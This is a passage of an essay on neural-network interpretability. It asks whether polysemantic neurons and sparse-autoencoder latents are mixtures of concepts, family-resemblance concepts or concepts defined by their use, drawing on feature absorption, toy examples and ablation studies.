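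The theorem needs no assumptions about the concepts, but for the same reason it shows very little. The proof doesn't depend on what *P* measures, so the theorem would hold for any third requirement. It also allows for cases where monosemanticity involves no trade-off, so Mencattini and colleagues' summary of it as "never a free lunch" is too strong. They acknowledge elsewhere that some data have no such trade-off.

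To show when the cost is positive, they need a more specific model. Each concept is either present or absent, and they make four assumptions:

1. The concepts' directions are at right angles to each other.
2. The SAE has no offsets.
3. A monosemantic SAE uses the same directions to read concepts and to write them. (They prove that this loses nothing.)
4. Each latent's direction is a plain sum of concepts, and a reconstruction contains each concept either completely or not at all.

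They describe the fourth as a genuine simplification. Given the first and the fourth, the rate and distortion of a monosemantic SAE always add up to the average number of concepts present. Each active latent can therefore remove only one unit of error. A latent for A + B can remove two units when both concepts are present, so mixing concepts can lower the sum of rate and distortion.

### A worked example

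This example doesn't come from the paper. Let A and B be concepts whose directions have length one and are at right angles. They occur together with probability 0.3, each occurs alone with probability 0.1, and neither occurs with probability 0.5.

If the SAE has only one latent and it points along A, it fails to reconstruct B whenever B is present, so the expected error is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.40. If the latent points along A + B, it perfectly reconstructs inputs that contain both concepts. When A or B occurs alone, the closest point along A + B is half of A plus half of B, which leaves a squared error of ¼ + ¼ = ½. The expected error is therefore 0.1 × ½ + 0.1 × ½ = 0.10. The mixed latent, which fires on "A or B", has a quarter of the error of the latent that points along A.

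With two latents, only one of which can be active at a time, the dictionary {A, B} omits one concept whenever both are present, for an error of 0.30. The dictionary {A, A + B} has an error only when B occurs alone, for a total of 0.1 × ½ = 0.05. To get this result, the SAE has to use the A + B latent whenever B is present, so the A latent is inactive on every input that contains B, even if the input also contains A.

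If both latents may be active at once, {A, B} makes no errors at all.

| Dictionary | Most latents active at once | Rate | Distortion | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 |
| {A + B} | 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| {A, B} | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 |
| {A, A + B} | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| {A, B} | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

In each row with zero polysemanticity, the rate and the distortion add up to 0.8, the average number of concepts present. The two mixed dictionaries do better, with totals of 0.6 and 0.55. The A latent in {A, A + B} gets a perfect score on *P* because *P* depends on the latent's direction and not on when the latent fires.

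The example departs from the fourth assumption because its latents can write half a concept. With all-or-nothing latents, the mixed dictionaries would have errors of 0.20 and 0.10 instead of 0.10 and 0.05, still lower than 0.40 and 0.30. But the labels would change. In Mencattini and colleagues' three-concept example, a combined latent fires only when both of its concepts are present, so a labeller would write "A and B". Here, a graded latent also fires weakly on one concept alone, so the label contains "or" instead.

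Mencattini and colleagues stress that mixing depends on how often concepts occur together, not on whether they are correlated. With two latents, the dictionary {A, A + B} is better than {A, B} if the concepts occur together more than half as often as B occurs alone. Two independent concepts that are each present half the time easily meet this condition, although their correlation is zero. Two concepts that occur together in 1% of inputs and alone in 3% each do not meet it, so the pure dictionary {A, B} is better, even though they occur together about six times as often as chance would predict.

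The example also helps explain an apparent disagreement with Bricken and colleagues, who in 2023 expected SAEs to avoid the kind of polysemanticity they had found in networks trained to predict the next token, because SAEs minimise squared error. Their argument was about concepts that never occur together. If A and B never occurred together in the example, and each occurred alone with probability 0.1, a single latent would have an error of 0.10 whether it pointed along A or along A + B. Squared error removes the incentive to mix the concepts in that case, but the incentive returns once they sometimes occur together.

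The paper's evidence comes from synthetic data, except for an audit of interpretability metrics on existing SAEs, which bears on labelling. Mencattini and colleagues trained SAEs on 20 concepts in six dimensions and penalised polysemanticity to varying degrees. The trade-off appeared there too, even though 20 directions can't all be at right angles in six dimensions. In a smaller experiment, an SAE's latents nearly matched single concepts at the start of training, then rotated into mixtures as its error fell.

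A neuron in superposition tends to join concepts that rarely occur together, such as dogs and cars, while an SAE latent on a tight budget tends to join concepts that often do. Many of the contexts that activate such a latent would contain both concepts, so the contexts would overlap. If the latent joined more concepts, its contexts might resemble the games in Wittgenstein's argument, where one has A and B, the next B and C, and so on. The mixture view can therefore account for features that seem to show family resemblance, which makes it stronger. It is also harder to refute, because its defenders can blame the SAE for any latent that stays disjunctive.

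### Feature absorption

Real SAEs also show the behavior of the A latent, which does not fire when B is present. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire where it should because a more specific latent fires in its place.

"A is for Absorption" studies first letters, where the right answer is always clear. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, it reports a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". This latent was active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word was active instead.

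This second latent carried the missing information. Chanin and colleagues had found a direction for "starts with S" by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the first letter from the network's activations. The "short" latent pointed only slightly in that direction, about a fifth as much as the main S latent did. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the main latent, so it contributed roughly the same amount. When they set it to zero, the model became much worse at naming the first letter of "short". The effect disappeared when they first removed the S component from the latent.

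They reproduced the effect in a toy SAE with four latents and four concepts whose directions were at right angles. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. Then they changed the data so that one concept occurred only when another, more common one was present. The latent for the common concept stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, and the latent for the rarer concept pointed along the sum of the two concepts' directions.

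This is the dictionary {A, A + B} again. In the worked example, B sometimes occurs without A, which makes the SAE slightly less accurate. Here, though, every token "short" starts with S, so absorption saves one active latent without reducing accuracy. Chanin and colleagues prove that in a hierarchy of this kind, absorption lowers the SAE's training loss.

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with more latents and in SAEs with fewer latents active at once, and they conclude that adjusting these two settings won't solve the problem. They also think their measure underestimates absorption. It counts a case only when the general latent is completely inactive and a single other latent clearly dominates, and it doesn't work in the model's later layers, where the information about the first letter has already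 moved to another token.

Absorption confuses a labeller in a different way from the cat and car neuron. The tokens that activate the S latent all start with S, but that trait doesn't define the latent, because "short" also starts with S and doesn't activate it. To find out whether the model represents a word as starting with S, a researcher has to check the S latent *or* the "short" latent *or* any others that have absorbed the letter. The SAE has created this "or" for what seems to be a single concept in the network.

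### Who decides what the concepts are?

The main objection to this view is that the results supporting it assume a list of true concepts. Elhage and colleagues generate their data from such a list, and Mencattini and colleagues define polysemanticity as distance from such a list. Someone who thinks a disjunctive feature can be a single concept will want to know where the list came from.

A latent's polysemanticity depends on which concepts we take to be the true ones. In the worked example, we could describe the same inputs by the sum A + B and the difference A − B, which are also at right angles. If these were the true concepts, the A + B latent, which looked like a mixture, would have a polysemanticity of 0, and the pure A latent would have a polysemanticity of ½, even though the SAE is unchanged.

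Elhage and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. They write that "cat" and "car" seem to be real features while "cat + car" seems to be a mixture, but they don't have a definition they are confident in. Under their working definition, which they admit is slightly circular, something is a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably have a neuron dedicated to it. This definition leaves room for family resemblance concepts, since a large enough network might well have a neuron for games.

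The objection is weaker against Chanin and colleagues. They also chose their concepts in advance, but nobody disputes that "short" starts with S, and their experiments show that the model uses the S component when it spells the word.

Defenders of the mixture view can reply that we don't need a complete list, because we can recognise a mixture by whether its parts behave independently. None of these papers sets out this reply in full, but they contain most of the material for it. Elhage and colleagues hope to describe a network's activations in terms of features whose meanings don't depend on the values of other features. Bricken and colleagues check their latents against effects on the model's output, which weren't used to train the SAE.

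Take the neuron for citations and Korean text, and suppose that we suspect Korean of being a separate part. We can check whether the presence of Korean tells us anything about the presence of citations. We can also look for a direction that is active on Korean alone, and see whether changing the activity along it affects only the prediction of Korean characters. If it does, the network treats Korean as separate, and we have learned this without assuming that Korean, or citations, can't be divided further. (Whether such divisions would eventually end in a unique set of atomic features is a separate question, on which there is a theorem.)

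I think this is a good reply for neurons in superposition, but it has two problems.

Statistical independence is a poor guide in exactly the cases where SAEs mix concepts. In the worked example, A and B have a correlation of 0.58, while A + B and A − B have a correlation of zero. Someone looking for uncorrelated quantities would therefore choose the sum and the difference, and conclude that the pure A latent was the mixture. But the sum and the difference, though uncorrelated, still depend on each other, because whenever the difference isn't zero, exactly one of the two concepts is present. A and B aren't independent either, so independence doesn't tell us which description to prefer.

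The other problem is that the parts of a real concept can also behave independently. A game can have a ball or not, and one player or several, in any combination. InceptionV1 has separate detectors for dog heads facing left and right, and *Zoom In* still counts the neuron that joins them as a detector of one thing. If the parts behave independently, the network can tell them apart, but it may also use the whole. To rule out that the network uses the cat and car neuron as a whole, we would have to show that later layers respond differently when cats activate it than when cars do, and the paper doesn't report such a test.

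## The view that a disjunctive feature can be one concept

A feature might respond to several things that the network can tell apart and still represent one concept. "Game" is one concept, even though people can easily tell chess from tennis. No published work seems to make the full argument for this view of features. Several writers have attacked the assumption that a feature ought to have one simple meaning, which removes an objection to the view but doesn't establish it. Establishing it also requires showing that an ordinary part of a network could represent a family resemblance concept. The worked examples that show this are reconstructions and don't appear in these writers' work.

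### Is "dog" a simple concept?

Lewis Smith worked on a Google DeepMind interpretability team but wrote *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) in his own name. He points out that research on SAEs assumes both superposition and that each direction will stand for something a person can understand in isolation. He calls the second assumption monosemanticity, and thinks superposition could be true without it.

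Smith complains that nobody has said what makes a concept simple. Dogs, the Golden Gate Bridge and Arabic all seem to be good candidates, but he asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds. If "dog" and "greyhound" are both simple, is one simpler than the other, and should a network have a separate feature for each? He also wonders whether English has any monosemantic words. He allows that one direction can be *more* monosemantic than a particular neuron, but he doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts for a network to find.

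Barez and colleagues recently defined a neuron as polysemantic if inputs for two distinct concepts both make it strongly active, and changing its activity on those inputs changes the model's behaviour for both concepts. Read literally, this definition makes a perfect dog detector polysemantic. "Poodle" and "greyhound" are distinct concepts, the neuron is active on both, and switching it off would presumably make the model worse at recognizing both. We could require the two concepts to be unrelated, as Olah and colleagues do, but then we need to know how closely related two concepts can be and still count as unrelated.

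We can't answer that question with existing tools either. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) split polysemantic neurons into several directions and let the user choose how finely to separate the concepts. This option is sensible, but it means we can't use the method to find out how many concepts there were to begin with.

Smith's argument shows only that being able to split a feature doesn't mean it needs splitting. He doesn't claim that any disjunctive feature is a single concept, and he refers to Wittgenstein for a different idea, that a feature's meaning is its use in the network.

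In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong. His main reason was that it leads to a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. This may be a good objection to explaining understanding with a catalogue of features, but it applies equally to features for "game" and "Arabic", so it doesn't favour family resemblance.

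### Concepts that the observer lacks

The forum author who found the neuron for cooking and erotica makes a similar argument about words. English speakers use "gate" for both pedestrian and vehicle gates. To speakers of a language with a separate word for each, the English word might look polysemantic, and they would label a feature for gates "pedestrian gate or vehicle gate". The author also mentions *taarof*, a Persian code of politeness that takes a string of words to describe in English.

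A comment under *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives an example from physics. Someone who has never heard of entropy is tracking a quantity, notices that it sometimes also goes up when two pockets of different gases mix, and decides that it "must be polysemantic". The quantity is entropy, which has a precise definition that the observer doesn't know.

These examples don't show that a concept can lack a common trait. The forum author says that "gate" has an identifiable core, and entropy has a definition, so both are like the example of the language without a word for "sibling".

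Another possible explanation for a feature that fires on garden gates, airport gates and logic gates is that it detects the word "gate". Ait Hou and Hwa selected neurons in GPT-2 that respond to a particular word and checked whether they distinguished its senses. About 67% did not, and only 0.1% clearly preferred one sense. We should therefore rule out a spelling detector before concluding that the network has a broad concept of gates.

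*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines a concept as a set of inputs. The set of inputs that activate a neuron is therefore a concept, whether or not people have a word for it. On this definition, a neuron is polysemantic only relative to a human vocabulary.

Zhang and colleagues looked for mismatches of this kind in 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using the same first-letter task as Chanin and colleagues. For each letter, they took the narrowest latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5% of these latents came close to matching the letter. The latent for "b", for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". Many of the extra tokens had the letter in second place, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the SAEs had learned something like "the letter near the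 start". Someone who thinks only in terms of first letters would need an "or" to describe this concept.

This also complicates the account of feature absorption. In one SAE, the latent for "s" missed 682 tokens that start with "s", and 306 of them activated a latent for the fragment "st". But the "st" latent also fired on "estanding", which doesn't start with "s". The two latents therefore overlap, and the "st" latent isn't just a special case of "starts with S" that fires in place of the general one. Some of the apparent gaps in the "s" latent may appear only because we define its concept by first letters. Chanin and colleagues' ablations still show that the model uses first letters when it spells.

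If a concept is just a set of inputs, then any set counts, including one made up of citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. We could invent a word for that set, but the neuron that responds to it would still be a mixture. A defender of the family resemblance view therefore has to say what distinguishes a family from an arbitrary collection.

### Any two of four traits

Suppose a neuron has four inputs, each equal to 1 if an item has a certain trait and 0 if it doesn't. The neuron gives each input a weight of 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so its activity is

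$$a = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 - 1.5)$$

For example, the four traits could be having rules, having a winner, taking skill and being done for fun. The neuron's activity is 0 with one trait, 0.5 with two, 1.5 with three and 2.5 with all four.

| Activity | Rules | Winner | Skill | Fun | Neuron's activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | yes | yes | yes | yes | 2.5 |
| Snakes and ladders | yes | yes | | yes | 1.5 |
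| A lawsuit | yes | yes | yes | | 1.5 |
| Juggling for pleasure | | | yes | yes | 0.5 |
| Tossing a coin to settle a dispute | yes | yes | | | 0.5 |
| A hot bath | | | | yes | 0 |

Any of six different pairs of traits is enough to make the neuron fire. No trait is necessary, because an item that lacks one can still have two of the other three. Juggling and the coin toss share none of the four traits, but snakes and ladders shares at least one with each. The activating contexts therefore have the structure that Wittgenstein described, and an ordinary neuron can detect them. The neuron's activity also gives degrees of membership, so chess counts as a better example of a game than juggling.

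The lawsuit scores as high as snakes and ladders, so the neuron represents a family resemblance concept that overlaps only partly with our concept of a game. If a labeller called the neuron "games", the label would wrongly exclude lawsuits.

The number of traits that a neuron requires determines how loose the family is. If there are *n* traits and the neuron requires at least *k* of them, any two members share at least 2*k* − *n* traits, or may share none if that number is negative. The minimum is three for Bambrough's objects, which have four traits out of five, and zero when the neuron requires two out of four. When *k* = *n*, every trait is necessary, as in an ordinary definition, and when *k* = 1, the definition is a plain list of traits joined by "or".

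The neuron for citations and Korean text seems to be at the second extreme. Simplify it to two inputs, one for citations and one for Korean, with a threshold of 0.5:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(x_{\text{citation}} + x_{\text{Korean}} - 0.5)$$

Either trait alone is enough to produce an activity of 0.5. In the two-of-four neuron, by contrast, a trait has no effect unless the item has at least one of the others.

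But we can't tell a family from a mixture by the weights alone, because the difference depends on the data. Suppose that the two-of-four neuron's data contain only items with traits 1 and 2 or items with traits 3 and 4. Nothing links the two groups, so the neuron in effect detects two unrelated bundles. If intermediate cases, with traits 2 and 3 or 1 and 4, are also common, the same neuron detects a family.

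Some families can't be detected by any single neuron. For a finite set of inputs, Zhang and colleagues prove that one ReLU neuron can fire on every member of a family and on nothing else exactly when the convex hull of the members doesn't touch the convex hull of the non-members. A set's convex hull is the smallest region that contains all its points and has no dents or holes. The earlier family of four games (AB, BC, CD and DA) fails this test if AC and BD are non-members, because the two groups have the same average, which lies in both hulls.

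A group of neurons can do better if we count an item as a member only when all of them fire. Then the condition is just that no non-member lies inside the members' hull. For the four games, three neurons are enough:

- One fires on items with at least two traits.
- One fires unless the item has both A and C.
- One fires unless the item has both B and D.

All three neurons fire together only on AB, BC, CD and DA. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows their method. Someone who inspected only one of the neurons would see it respond to much more than the family, and might well call it polysemantic. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about their experiments, in which an unselective latent could supply an essential boundary for a selective group.

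### Why the traits have to go together

A network may be able to compute "any two of four" even when doing so isn't useful. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) suggests when that would be the case. If the properties of the input are independent and don't interact in the process that generates the data, we can confidently call a neuron that combines them polysemantic. By that standard, a two-of-four neuron with four independent traits is a mixture, even though its members overlap.

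The defender therefore needs the traits to occur together. Suppose that 10% of inputs belong to some kind. Each trait occurs in 70% of inputs of that kind and in 3% of the others, and within each group the traits are independent. No trait is necessary or sufficient for belonging to the kind. If we know only that an input has trait 1, the chance that it belongs to the kind is 72%. If we know that the two-of-four neuron fired, the chance is 95%. The neuron also fires on 92% of inputs of that kind. A network that had to predict something about the kind would benefit from learning this neuron.

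This gives a better reason than the overlaps alone to call the neuron's concept a single concept. But it also brings back Mandelbaum's point about families. If the traits occur together because of a common cause, then most members do have something in common, as the Churchills have their ancestry. The defender can reply that the traits may tend to cluster without a common cause, and that a network that receives only the traits as input can't distinguish the two cases.

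### Two replies

An opponent might answer that the members of the two-of-four family do share a trait, which is having at least two of the four features. This trait is better than the disjunction in §67 because it gives a rule for new cases. People also use concepts of this form. For example, doctors used to diagnose "systemic inflammatory response syndrome" from at least two of four signs, including a fast pulse and an abnormal temperature.

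If the opponent is right, the defender can no longer say that the members have nothing in common, only that none of the four traits belongs to every member. But the opponent concedes more, because a feature with a single defining rule is hardly a mixture that researchers need to split. By the same reasoning, the contexts that activate the neuron for citations and Korean would also share a trait, since each contains at least one of the two. Every neuron passes this test, because all its activating contexts push it over its threshold, so the test can't distinguish mixtures from other neurons.

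The other reply is that the four traits are the real features and the neuron merely adds them up. This view is useful in practice, because a researcher who had found directions for rules, winners, skill and fun could say exactly why the neuron fired on a lawsuit. But we can't predict when the neuron fires from a list of the traits unless we also know the threshold. And if a later layer receives input only from this neuron, it gets 0.5 for both juggling and the coin toss and can't distinguish them.

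*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends separating two senses of "feature", the vehicle, which is the part of the network that represents something, and the content, which is what that part represents. Each of the four inputs can be a vehicle with its own content, which leaves open whether the neuron that combines them is a fifth vehicle with its own content.

The second reply may also rule out too much. "Takes skill" is no simpler than "game", and a network would have to compute it from something else. The forum author who wrote about gates notes that even the Golden Gate Bridge, a famous example of an SAE feature, could be a combination of "suspension bridge", "San Francisco", "orange" and "steel". An opponent who doesn't count features built from other features will have very few left. The reply is convincing, though, if later layers read the four traits directly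 and ignore the neuron. In that case the neuron's threshold has no effect on those layers, and we have little reason to credit the network with a fifth concept.

### Neurons with offshoots

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works for the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He no longer thinks that the cat and car neuron joins unrelated things. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he believes cat faces and car fronts share a pointed, V-shaped contour. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes push its activity the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires on pool tables but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

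If Cammarata is right, the things this neuron detects share a common trait that he and his co-authors missed in 2020, rather than just a family resemblance. The neuron's failure to respond to the dobermann is decent evidence for this, since a neuron for animal faces should have responded. But their feature visualizations also contained furry legs, which aren't obviously V-shaped.

Another of his examples is closer to Wittgenstein. A neuron in a language model responds to "iy", to "diy" and to "do it yourself". The first two share letters and the last two share a meaning, but "iy" and "do it yourself" have almost nothing in common. Cammarata thinks this happens because, during training, a neuron comes to detect new things related to what it already detects, a pattern he calls recursive generalization. Wittgenstein gave much the same account of how the concept of number grows.

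Cammarata thinks that such neurons are the norm. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open model, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, while about 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is apparently one of the two directions in which a neuron's activity can move. He also found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL.

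The blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that these figures can't be compared directly with the 1.7% of GPT-2 XL neurons that OpenAI's labels explained in 2023, though the difference looks dramatic. The 2023 labels had to explain over half of the variance in a neuron's activity, and a neuron with one main function can still do much that its label leaves out. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic.

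### An excuse for every failure

Nanda's objection illustrates the main danger of this view, which is that a labeller who can't find a common trait can always call the feature a family resemblance concept. If "related offshoots" are allowed, Richman's problem of wide-open texture returns, and researchers would never have to admit that an SAE had failed to separate two concepts. Smith says that one could rescue the hypothesis he attacks by defining "feature" more vaguely, and that vague hypotheses are hard to disprove. Both remarks apply equally to family resemblance.

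The geometry of a ReLU neuron makes the danger worse. The neuron is active for every input on one side of a flat boundary, so if it responds to one cluster of inputs, it will often respond to whatever lies beyond that cluster. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on overlapping synthetic clusters with no built-in hierarchy and still found one. The regions that the SAEs assigned to inner clusters covered 92–95% of the neighbouring outer clusters, while the regions assigned to outer clusters covered 70–73% of the inner ones. They warn that an apparent family of features may reflect this geometry rather than meaning.

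To avoid the danger, defenders need a constraint that none of these writers states. They should name a short list of traits before looking at new inputs, and the list should predict which new combinations will activate the feature. An activity with rules and fun should activate the two-of-four neuron even if the labeller has never seen that combination, but an activity with rules alone should not. The traits should also occur together in the data more often than chance would predict. The neuron for citations and Korean fails because Korean text activates it even when the text contains no citations.

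The list of traits has to be short, because a labeller who may invent a new trait for every passage will always find overlaps. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) takes a similar precaution when looking for divisions rather than overlaps. Its index measures how well the contexts that most strongly activate a neuron divide into distinct groups, and is calibrated against a null baseline. Defenders of family resemblance could give labellers a few dozen randomly chosen passages and count how often the labellers find a family in those too.

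## The view that a feature's meaning lies in how the network uses it

The mixture view and the family resemblance view both start from what activates a feature. On a third view, whether a feature is one concept also depends on what the rest of the network does when the feature is active, so a list of activating contexts isn't enough to decide the question.

Smith takes this idea from §43 of *Philosophical Investigations*, where Wittgenstein writes that, in a large class of cases, "the meaning of a word is its use in the language". For Smith, the meaning of a feature is its use in the network. He adds that this use may vary by context, so it may be a mistake to give each feature one label and expect it to hold everywhere.

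### Noun-number features and loop counters

One of Smith's examples comes from his own work using SAEs to study how Pythia, a family of small language models, handles relative clauses. After "The keys that the man dropped", for instance, a model has to track that "keys" is plural to continue with "are" and not "is". Several latents seemed to do this. But when Smith looked at the passages from the whole dataset that activated them most strongly, many of these latents seemed to have a more specific role. He argues that this doesn't give them a more specific meaning in the circuit (the set of connected features that does the task), where all that matters is whether the noun is plural.

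Smith mentions this in passing and doesn't describe the passages. Suppose one such latent activated most strongly on passages about ingredients and sports teams. A labeller would write "ingredients or sports teams" and might want to split the latent, although the circuit uses it only to choose between "is" and "are".

His other example is hypothetical. A computer program that repeats a step ten times needs a variable to count the repetitions. The variable has one simple function, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. Smith sees no reason why a network couldn't contain variables like this, and thinks we could understand one only by understanding the procedure it belongs to. He doesn't think a latent for the *n*th item in a list is a good example, because the items are in the text. If a feature were active on the third step of some internal procedure, its contexts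 might include a sum, a legal clause and a line of code, with no similarities in content.

That feature would be as much a mixture as the neuron for citations and Korean text if we judged it by overlapping similarities, but it would be one thing if we judged it by use. Smith doesn't point to a loop counter in a real network, so the example shows only that the two standards can give different results.

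### A test by removal

Smith's view suggests an experiment, though he doesn't propose one. Researchers would sort a feature's activating contexts into kinds, such as cat faces and car fronts, then set the feature to zero in each kind and record what changes in later layers. If the same things change in the same direction across all the kinds, the network uses the feature as one concept. If the changes agree within each kind but differ between kinds, the feature is a mixture.

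Here is a small example. Neuron *n* has an activity of 1 on both cats and cars, neuron *c* has an activity of 1 on cats only, and neuron *k* has an activity of 1 on cars only. Two neurons in the next layer read them:

$$\text{cat} = \text{ReLU}(n + c - 1), \qquad \text{car} = \text{ReLU}(n + k - 1)$$

On a picture of a cat, the cat neuron's activity is 1 and the car neuron's is 0. Removing *n* lowers the cat neuron's activity to 0 and leaves the car neuron's unchanged. On a picture of a car, removing *n* lowers only the car neuron's activity. So the removal affects a different neuron in each case, even though *n* sends the next layer the same signal both times.

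If one later neuron copies the activity of the neuron that fires on any two of four traits, removing the earlier neuron lowers the later one's activity by 2.5 on chess and by 0.5 on juggling. The sizes differ, but the same later neuron changes in the same direction, so by this test the earlier neuron represents one concept.

This also solves the problem of the perfect dog detector, which counted as polysemantic under Barez and colleagues' definition because switching it off affects both poodles and greyhounds. The test here is whether switching it off affects both breeds in the same way.

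### Labels that describe effects

Researchers usually label a feature from the text that activates it, which leaves out what the feature does. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of labelling features by their effects in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. The first applies the model's final step, which turns activations into a score for each possible next token, directly to the feature's direction. This lists the tokens the feature promotes. The second sets the feature to a high value on 32 short random passages and records which tokens' scores change most on average. A language model then writes a label from the list.

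They checked each label against both inputs and outputs. For inputs, a language model wrote sentences that should activate the feature and sentences that shouldn't. For outputs, they amplified the feature while the model being studied wrote text, then did the same with two random features. Another language model had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the label, which it would get right a third of the time by guessing.

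Labels based on activating contexts described a feature's inputs better than labels based on its direction, but described its outputs less well. For one group of latents in Gemma 2 2B, the context-based labels led to the right text 49% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the direction-based labels and about 66% for labels that combined the methods.

One feature in the paper is active mainly on competitive business and financial text, but it promotes words about war. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that it stands for war in phrases like "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". A label that listed trade, auctions and culture would seem odd until we knew that the feature promotes the word "war".

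They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 latents whose labels had passed both checks. The labels were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the promoted tokens expressed a broader concept than the contexts did, which is roughly what Smith noticed in his noun-number latents. In another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, and in 13% they had no clear relation.

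Some latents look "dead" because nothing in the dataset activates them, so their list of contexts is empty. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts based on the tokens that such latents promote or suppress, and these prompts activated 62% of the latents sampled from one part of the model but only 9% from another.

However, neither method carries out the removal test. Each gives one list of tokens per feature, so a feature that does one thing with cats and another with cars would still get a single list. The methods would also describe a loop counter poorly, because they can describe only effects that can be expressed as tokens.

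Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, come closer by changing a latent's activity in contexts where it is already active. Their system, an AI agent that runs its own experiments, writes one label for what activates the latent, one for what it promotes, and one for how the two are connected. They classified 215 latents for which the first two labels had passed their checks:

| Relation between contexts and effects | Share | Example of contexts | Example of promoted tokens |
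|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but connected concepts | 63.7% | tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | the word "progress" | "whilst", "enquiry" |

The large middle group is less impressive than it looks, because people and language models can connect almost any two things. One latent in this group is active on "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel", and its label links them on the grounds that isolation evokes negative feelings. Two researchers rated a sample of these connecting labels, and their ratings agreed well with the automatic scores, but this shows only that people find the same connections plausible. A useful control would be to pair one latent's contexts with another latent's effects and count how often the judges still found a connection.

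### Grouping features by role

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used roles more directly in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They replaced part of a language model with an approximation built from features similar to SAE latents. For a given prompt, they could then graph which active features contributed to which others. The graphs were too large to read, so they grouped features that had the same role.

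Ameisen and colleagues studied a prompt in which the model had to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", with the N already supplied. Three features were active on "Digital", each of which responds to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features contributed to the same later features, so the researchers treated them as a unit. They checked the grouping by reversing the activity of the whole unit, which weakened the later features for saying "DA".

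For another prompt, about which sport Michael Jordan plays, they put a feature in the "Michael Jordan" group even though it responds more strongly to the word "synergy". They call this feature polysemantic, but its response to "synergy" made no difference on that prompt. So we can learn from its role what it contributes there, but not whether it is one concept in general. Smith might accept this, since he doesn't expect a feature's meaning to be the same everywhere. But someone deciding whether to split the feature needs to know what it does on other prompts too.

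Arithmetic gives the clearest case of different inputs with one use. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, features for saying a number that ends in 5 receive input from one feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, and from another for adding numbers that end in 7 and 8. Someone who couldn't add would describe the inputs as "6 and 9, or 7 and 8", but the network uses both pairs to produce the same last digit. Both pairs have sums that end in 5, so in this example the use reveals a trait that the inputs already share.

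Ameisen and colleagues still made mistakes when they labelled these features from contexts alone. They took the feature for 6 and 9 to be a general feature for sums ending in 5, because of the numbers that followed in the text.

One use can also involve many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. They had to group several features by hand to approximate a "say 'during'" feature. That group would have a disjunctive description, although its effect is to promote one word.

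Later work has automated the grouping, but it does not group features by role. In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, a language model sorts features into groups by their descriptions. On questions about capitals that require an intermediate step, it found a group for that step in 97 of 100 prompts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* groups features by how they respond to a small set of test prompts. Both methods save a lot of labour, but because they rely on descriptions or activity, they can inherit the errors that led people to look at roles.

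### Removing one latent in many contexts

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ran an experiment close to the removal test. They took latents from three kinds of SAE for Gemma 2 2B and removed each one in up to 64 contexts where it was active. Each removal changes the scores of all possible next tokens, and they compared the directions of these changes across contexts.

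One set of latents was selected for its role in recalling which country a city is in. Across the three SAEs, 10,632 of these latents had enough data to analyse. Only 25 had effects that consistently pointed in one direction. Another 2,032 (19%) had effects that varied but were mostly confined to a few dimensions, and about 80% had no pattern that simple.

Even fewer latents, only 12, showed the pattern we would expect from a mixture, which is several distinct directions that are each consistent. This isn't strong evidence against mixtures, because all the prompts were about cities and might not have included a latent's other meanings. Hoang and colleagues also warn that several distinct directions wouldn't prove that a latent is polysemantic, since the directions might reflect different prompt templates or positions in the text.

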